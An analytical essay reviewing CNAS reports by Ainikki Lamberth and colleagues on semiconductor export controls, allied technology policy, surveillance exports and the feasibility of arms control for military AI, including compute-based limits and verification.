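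CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By selling them, the United States would give up years of advantage in return for a slowdown in Chinese chip development that Beijing could prevent. Rasser and Lamberth's case therefore looks weak for advanced AI chips. It is still reasonable for the ordinary chips in cars and appliances, where the security risk is much smaller.

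Chip controls are also hard to enforce. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to gaps in enforcement, a fast-growing grey market and algorithms that adapt to scarce hardware. Smugglers can hide chips in ordinary cargo, but an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. The CNAS authors could have given more emphasis to this practical advantage of equipment controls.

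### Chip factories at home

The 2019 paper also called for more chips to be made in places the United States could trust. By 2016, the Pentagon had accredited about 20 "trusted" foundries, and IBM ran the ones that made most of the Pentagon's leading-edge custom chips. GlobalFoundries, an American company with owners in the United Arab Emirates, then bought IBM's plants, and they lost their trusted status. With no good alternative, the Pentagon still signed a seven-year contract with GlobalFoundries.

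A new advanced chip plant could cost $20 billion, and the Pentagon buys too few chips to keep one in business. Lamberth and her co-authors therefore suggested paying to retool existing American-owned plants, some of which need new equipment every two or three years. They also proposed partnerships with American companies to make and test secure chips.

For larger projects, they wanted an international consortium to share the cost of new foundries. Taiwan had more than 70 percent of the contract chipmaking market, and a conflict with China could cut off that supply. They said the consortium should include the United States, Japan and the Netherlands because those countries led in chipmaking equipment. But much of the expertise in running the most advanced plants was in Taiwan and South Korea, so a consortium without them would have known less about how to use that equipment.

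The CHIPS and Science Act went well beyond the retooling proposal. It provided $39 billion to build, expand or modernise American plants, according to *America Pushes Its CHIPS All In, Will it Pay Off?*, along with a 25 percent tax credit that the Congressional Budget Office expected to cost $24 billion through 2031. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) explains that the subsidies were meant to offset a cost disadvantage of up to 40 percent for leading-edge production. The act also set aside $11 billion for research and created a public–private technology centre. It didn't set up the consortium; Washington instead offered grants to foreign manufacturers, including Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, to build in the United States.

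Speaking to Roaten about replacing the weapons sent to Ukraine, Lamberth said chips "are required to build back those stockpiles". Many missiles use older chips, so her remark is a better argument for modernising existing plants than for building the $20 billion plants that AI needs.

### The technology alliance

*Taking the Helm* calls for a small, formal alliance of democracies that lead in technology. Its members would set up joint research centres and share the costs. A talent network would let scientists and engineers travel, live and work in one another's countries, which would have meant easier US visas. The members would also diversify their supply chains together and coordinate how they protect sensitive technologies.

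The alliance would also work on international standards, the technical rules that let different companies' products work together. A company whose patents are part of a standard can collect royalties from its rivals, and Rasser and Lamberth thought China was trying to build global standards around its own technology. They wanted public money to help companies send full delegations to standards bodies and submit more proposals, and they wanted reforms to stop countries voting as blocs. Those reforms conflict somewhat with the alliance's own work on standards, because members that agreed their positions in advance could look like a bloc.

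The 2021 CNAS report *From Plan to Action* proposed that the State Department create a Technology Partnership Office, led by an assistant secretary, to run such partnerships. National Security Council staff were then doing the work, and Costello, Rasser and Lamberth thought it needed a permanent office. A 2021 Senate bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act, included such an office. In January 2023 the State Department opened an office for critical and emerging technology that did similar work, but it was led by a special envoy instead of an assistant secretary.

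Governments have built parts of the alliance separately. Japan, India, Australia and the United States set up a technology working group in 2021. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, NATO launched an innovation programme called DIANA in 2022, DIANA now has 16 accelerators for start-ups, and 24 governments back the NATO Innovation Fund. Both NATO schemes focus on defence. The closest match on supply chains is Pax Silica, a coalition for AI and chips that the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members include the United Arab Emirates, so it isn't an alliance of democracies.

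### Norms and surveillance technology

Lamberth and her co-authors wanted the allies to agree on acceptable uses of AI, starting from principles the United States had already endorsed at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They also recommended the ethics principles that the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, had proposed in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020.

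Their main example of unacceptable use was Xinjiang, where China had detained more than a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Facial recognition gates controlled movement between neighbourhoods, and the authorities forcibly collected voice, gait and genetic data. Some American companies and universities had helped develop such technology, occasionally without realising it. The State Department had drafted guidance for exporters, but it was voluntary.

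The authors wanted binding limits. They asked Congress to extend a 1990 law, which already restricted exports of crime-control equipment to China, to hardware that recognises faces, voices or gaits. They also wanted more companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Other proposals would have barred Americans from investing in companies such as the Chinese facial recognition firm SenseTime, and sanctioned individuals involved in abuses.

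The executive branch did some of this without new legislation. It sanctioned senior Xinjiang officials in July 2020, and in December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. These measures make it harder for Americans to contribute to the abuses, which was one of the proposals' aims. They probably do much less to stop the surveillance, since China makes its own cameras and recognition software and sells them abroad.

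### Allies with different interests

Most of these plans depend on countries that trade heavily with China and don't always share Washington's view of it. Lamberth addressed this problem most fully in CNAS's *Lighting the Path* (2022), a proposed technology strategy for the United States and Europe that she wrote with six colleagues. In announcing it, CNAS (2022) listed disagreements over digital sovereignty, competition policy, privacy and China.

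Lamberth and her co-authors wanted to narrow the disagreements between the United States and Europe where possible and keep the rest from blocking cooperation. On privacy, where Europe had gone further in legislating, they wanted Congress to pass a national data protection law. For AI, they proposed joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision, and compatible standards for the EU's AI Act and the US government's voluntary risk framework. They also wanted closer coordination of export controls and investment screening, and a dialogue on limiting investment in rival countries.

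For technologies that only a few countries supply, they recommended "ad hoc coalitions" on export controls while governments worked towards a new multilateral regime. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main regime for dual-use goods, includes Russia and works by consensus, so it was of little use against China or Russia. A coalition needs only the countries that make the product. The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules of 2023 followed this model, but no new multilateral regime has replaced Wassenaar.

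Small coalitions also concentrate the costs on a few companies. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States tried to persuade European governments to restrict parts for ASML's machines, a step that would have hurt the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf and the chemical company BASF. CEPA's *Export Controls* describes Germany as sceptical of the trade-offs of following American policy so closely. The 2019 report proposed federal research money partly to make up for American equipment makers' lost sales, but none of the recommendations in *Lighting the Path* would compensate European ones.

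Subsidies caused further friction. Three weeks after President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, *Lighting the Path* urged both sides to avoid a subsidy race. European governments complained that Washington hadn't consulted them before offering foreign companies money to build in America. By October 2025, the German Marshall Fund (2025) was describing the United States and Europe as increasingly competing rather than collaborating. The H200 decision two months later made cooperation even harder to justify, because Washington was now letting Nvidia sell chips to China after asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up equipment sales there.

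## AI risks and arms control for military AI

AI would still pose risks even if export controls and alliances kept the United States ahead of China. In the 2019 CNAS report *The American AI Century*, Lamberth and her co-authors sort these risks into three kinds. Misuse means that people use an AI system unethically, for example to spread disinformation with synthetic speech. Accidents happen when a system behaves in unexpected ways. Structural risks arise when AI disrupts politics, the economy or society. They add that these conditions also affect how AI is developed, because competition can lead developers to race to be first and take shortcuts on safety.

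That last point counts against the report's main message, because if racing makes developers careless, calling for five times as much federal research money may encourage that carelessness. Robert Work's foreword even presents the space race as a model. Chinese officials could see the report as a reason to speed up, and US officials could then see China's response as a reason to go faster themselves.

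Lamberth and her co-authors don't answer this objection directly. They want the government to work with researchers on AI safety and misuse, fund research on transparent systems, and write guidelines for assessing all three kinds of risk. They also want the United States to agree on norms with its allies. These steps could make American systems safer, but they wouldn't slow a race with China, which wouldn't be party to those norms. They imply that a democracy should lead because China will pursue AI whatever Washington does. That is a good reason not to fall behind, but it doesn't show that a wider lead would make anyone more careful. An agreement with China could address the race itself, and Lamberth examined that possibility with Paul Scharre.

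### Why arms control succeeds or fails

Scharre and Lamberth set out their argument in the 2022 CNAS report *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They published a revised version, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2023. They define arms control as restraint that states agree on, formally or tacitly, in developing, making, fielding or using weapons. Such restraint is rare, so they look for what the successful cases have in common.

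Scharre and Lamberth start from the work of two legal scholars. Sean Watts lists six properties that affect whether states will regulate a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds, how much it disrupts society, and its notoriety. Rebecca Crootof lists eight factors that affect bans, including needless suffering, harm to civilians, the lack of an alternative weapon, the clarity of the ban, and which countries join. Scharre and Lamberth sort most of these factors into two dimensions and add the problem of checking compliance, which does not appear in their description of either list.

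The first dimension is desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately, or threatens the political order or international stability. Governments want to keep a weapon and deny it to their enemies, so most will give it up only if their enemies do too. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

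Feasibility, the second dimension, depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether states can verify that others are obeying, and how many states have to agree. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Governments broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs even though they had no formal agreement.

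### Lasers, gas, nuclear weapons and submarines

| Weapon or use | Desirability of control | Feasibility of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers that blind permanently | High | High | Ban has held so far |
| Chemical weapons | High since the First World War | High | Ban mostly holds, with serious violations |
| Nuclear weapons | Low for abolition | Higher for limits between two powers | Limits but no disarmament |
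| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High before each world war | Low | Restraint collapsed in both wars |

Armies give up little under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because they can still use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. The ban covers any laser designed to blind permanently, whatever its power or range, so its wording still applies as the technology improves.

The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. Gas killed about 90,000 people during the war, less than 1 percent of its dead. In the Second World War, the major powers held large stocks but hardly used them in battle. Scharre and Lamberth explain that governments by then knew gas wouldn't decide the war and feared retaliation in kind. Japan did use gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

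"No gas" was also a line that both sides could recognise. The CNAS report quotes the economist Thomas Schelling as observing that "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Bombing cities had no such line. In August 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit central London, Britain then bombed Berlin, and restraint soon collapsed.

Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but their owners value them too highly to give them up. Washington and Moscow still negotiated complicated limits. It helped that only two governments had to agree and that the rules applied in peacetime.

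The submarine rules failed because crews couldn't follow them and survive. Maritime law required an attacker to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine lost its main protection when it surfaced, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Germany mostly complied in 1914, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. Germany turned to unrestricted attacks in 1917. Governments reaffirmed the old rules in 1930 and 1936, then broke them again in World War II.

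### Banning AI or banning one use of it

A ban on all military AI would fail almost every part of this test. AI has no agreed definition, and armies use it for tasks as ordinary as predicting when a vehicle will need repairs. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Many states would have to join, most of their armed forces expect AI to be valuable, and a weapon with AI can look exactly like one without it.

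A narrow limit has a better chance of succeeding. Their most concrete proposal is an agreement on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Neither navy would give up a weapon, both would like to avoid collisions, and sailors could see most violations. But the agreement would restrain military AI very little, and the proposals that pass the test most easily are often those that require the least of governments.

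Scharre and Lamberth argue that past attempts to control particular weapons can guide policy on AI, even though AI is a general-purpose technology. They point out that chemistry and the internal combustion engine were general-purpose too, and states still tried to regulate gas shells, aircraft and submarines. Some of those efforts failed, but not because the weapons were too hard to define.

This works for AI in a distinct machine, such as an autonomous ship, but less well for large language models. In the 2023 article, Lamberth and Scharre write that models such as GPT-4 are "inherently dual use" because general training also gives them abilities that could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. A government can ban gas shells and keep its chemical industry, but it can't easily remove the dangerous uses from a general model. The industrial-age cases are therefore a poor guide to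 controlling these models.

### Inspections and visible behaviour

Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to verify an agreement. One is intrusive inspections, which would let outsiders examine a state's weapons and software. These inspections would also expose weaknesses to a rival, and a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Possible remedies include tools that check software without revealing its contents, devices that watch continuously for changes, and chips with the permitted code built in. With continuous monitoring, however, a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and lead a rival to wrongly suspect cheating.

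AI companies have begun to test a civilian version of arms inspection. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An international agency could work in a similar way, seeing secrets and reporting only whether a state complied. It would need far more trust, because armies have more to lose than companies. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its own risk staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A permanent presence would make it harder to change a system unnoticed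 after an inspection.

Another option is to regulate behaviour that other states can see, regardless of the software that produces it. This suits ships and aircraft, although a software update could change their behaviour overnight. It doesn't work for systems hidden inside a command centre, such as Scharre and Lamberth's example of AI in nuclear command and control.

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known US–China commitment on military AI, but neither side can observe whether the other complies. Both may comply anyway, since neither leader has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. For the same reason, the commitment is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on limits that required them to give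 up something they want.

### Small armed drones

States can also limit physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight or payload. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles because outsiders couldn't easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

Scharre and Lamberth apply the idea to swarms of small drones that attack people. A ban on autonomous drones alone would be difficult to verify, since a remotely piloted drone may look identical. They suggest that states could instead prohibit all small armed drones, with or without AI, so that inspectors would not need to examine the software.

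This solves one problem but creates a larger one, because armies would also have to give up piloted drones, which Russia and Ukraine have used in enormous numbers since 2022. Few governments that have watched that war would agree, so the proposal now fails on desirability. Verification is also harder than the missile comparison implies. A soldier can attach a grenade to a commercial drone in minutes, so the feature the ban depends on is easy to change and not visible in advance. Because the parts are cheap, dozens of states and many armed groups would have to comply.

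A narrower ban could follow the laser protocol by covering only drones designed to select and attack people without human approval. Armies would give up less, but verification would again depend on knowing what the software does. No version of the ban would be both easy to verify and widely supported.

### Limits on compute

The fourth route is to control the chips needed to train large models. This route takes up a much larger share of the 2023 article than of the 2022 report. Chips are physical objects, and a developer needs thousands of them, so controls could work even if some chips slipped through.

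The main weakness of chip limits is that they are much less effective once somebody steals, leaks or publishes a trained model, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months of the originals, and Meta's LLaMA leaked online. Lamberth and Scharre therefore also proposed export controls on some trained models, security rules for the companies that make them, and mandatory reporting of large training runs.

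Better algorithms also weaken any fixed compute limit. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, an image recognition database, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a system that took 10^26 operations to train would take a sixteenth as many three years later.

Anthropic's figures show that this is already a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26 as its general reporting threshold. The kind of rule Lamberth and Scharre wanted would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models if set at that level. In *backslashN's Shortform*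 on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would bring in more developers each time. A better target may be the compute that companies use for research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

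software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

On that formula, halving a company's research compute while its labour stayed the same would slow its progress by about 27 percent, which is substantial but much less than half. Large training runs also still matter somewhat. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help more as training compute grows, so developers with few chips gain less from them.

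But research is harder to define than a training run. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to specify which uses of compute a limit should cover. They accept that counting all of an AI company's work would be simplest, but prefer a narrower definition so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety. Schelling's contrast between "no gas" and "some gas" also applies here, because every exemption gives companies an opportunity to relabel restricted work as exempt.

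OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures the model instead of the chips used to train it, so it accounts for better algorithms. But it doesn't measure capabilities developers add later through reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a country could stay within the loss limit and still build a more capable system.

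Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreement between states, but their leading example of compute limits as arms control is the American chip controls of October 2022, which China never accepted. They want Washington to constrain China's production of advanced chips and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Those measures may slow China, but they give Beijing no reason to restrain itself. Lamberth and Scharre consider reciprocity the main reason that states comply with agreements. Washington could offer access to chips in return for verified limits, but Lamberth and Scharre don't propose this.

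### Can anyone judge a weapon in advance?

It is easy to assign a weapon's military value and horribleness once the outcome of arms control is known. Scharre and Lamberth write that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. If the main evidence that people find blinding especially horrible is that governments banned it, horribleness doesn't explain the ban.

Expanding bullets are another awkward case. Police forces prefer them because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies should want them too, but most have followed an 1899 ban. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to an earlier ban on exploding bullets, since agreements often build on previous ones. That may be correct, but almost any exception could easily be explained away in this manner.

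The CNAS report concedes that the value and horror of a new weapon may become clear only when it is used. Nobody knew before 1915, for example, how useful poison gas would be. This limits what the report can predict about AI, whose military uses are still changing.

The feasibility half holds up better, because people can assess much of it beforehand. A naval officer in 1907 could have worked out that a submarine had no room for a merchant crew. Today people can likewise see that a software limit is hard to verify. The framework is more useful for finding faults in a draft treaty than for forecasting which treaties will succeed.

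### The talks on autonomous weapons

Campaigners want a treaty before autonomous weapons become common. Stop Killer Robots, which issued *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, seeks new international law to ensure human control over force. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross also called on states to act. Scharre and Lamberth's history supports the urgency, since armies find it easier to give up weapons they don't yet rely on. It gives less support to the wording "meaningful human control", which leaves states to argue about how much control is enough. A soldier who approves every strike has control, but so, to some degree, does one who sends a drone to search an area for an hour.

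Sceptics of AI arms control argue that a technology developed mainly by civilian companies is too widespread to control. This is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of AI, but a weaker one against banning a particular weapon. States banned land mines and cluster munitions without formal inspections, even though mines are easy to make.

The latest UN talks, in Geneva in November 2026, ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments did not commit to binding rules, although most supported work towards a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026, and Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening them. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

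The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers, which suggests that consensus can work when no major power badly wants the weapon, but at least one major power badly wants autonomous weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as was done for land mines and cluster munitions. It might stigmatise the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither earlier ban. Crootof doubts that a ban should be called successful when the countries that make or use the weapon haven't joined. In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre hoped that the United States and China would lead and others would follow, but in Geneva smaller powers led, and the United States was among those accused of holding them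 back.
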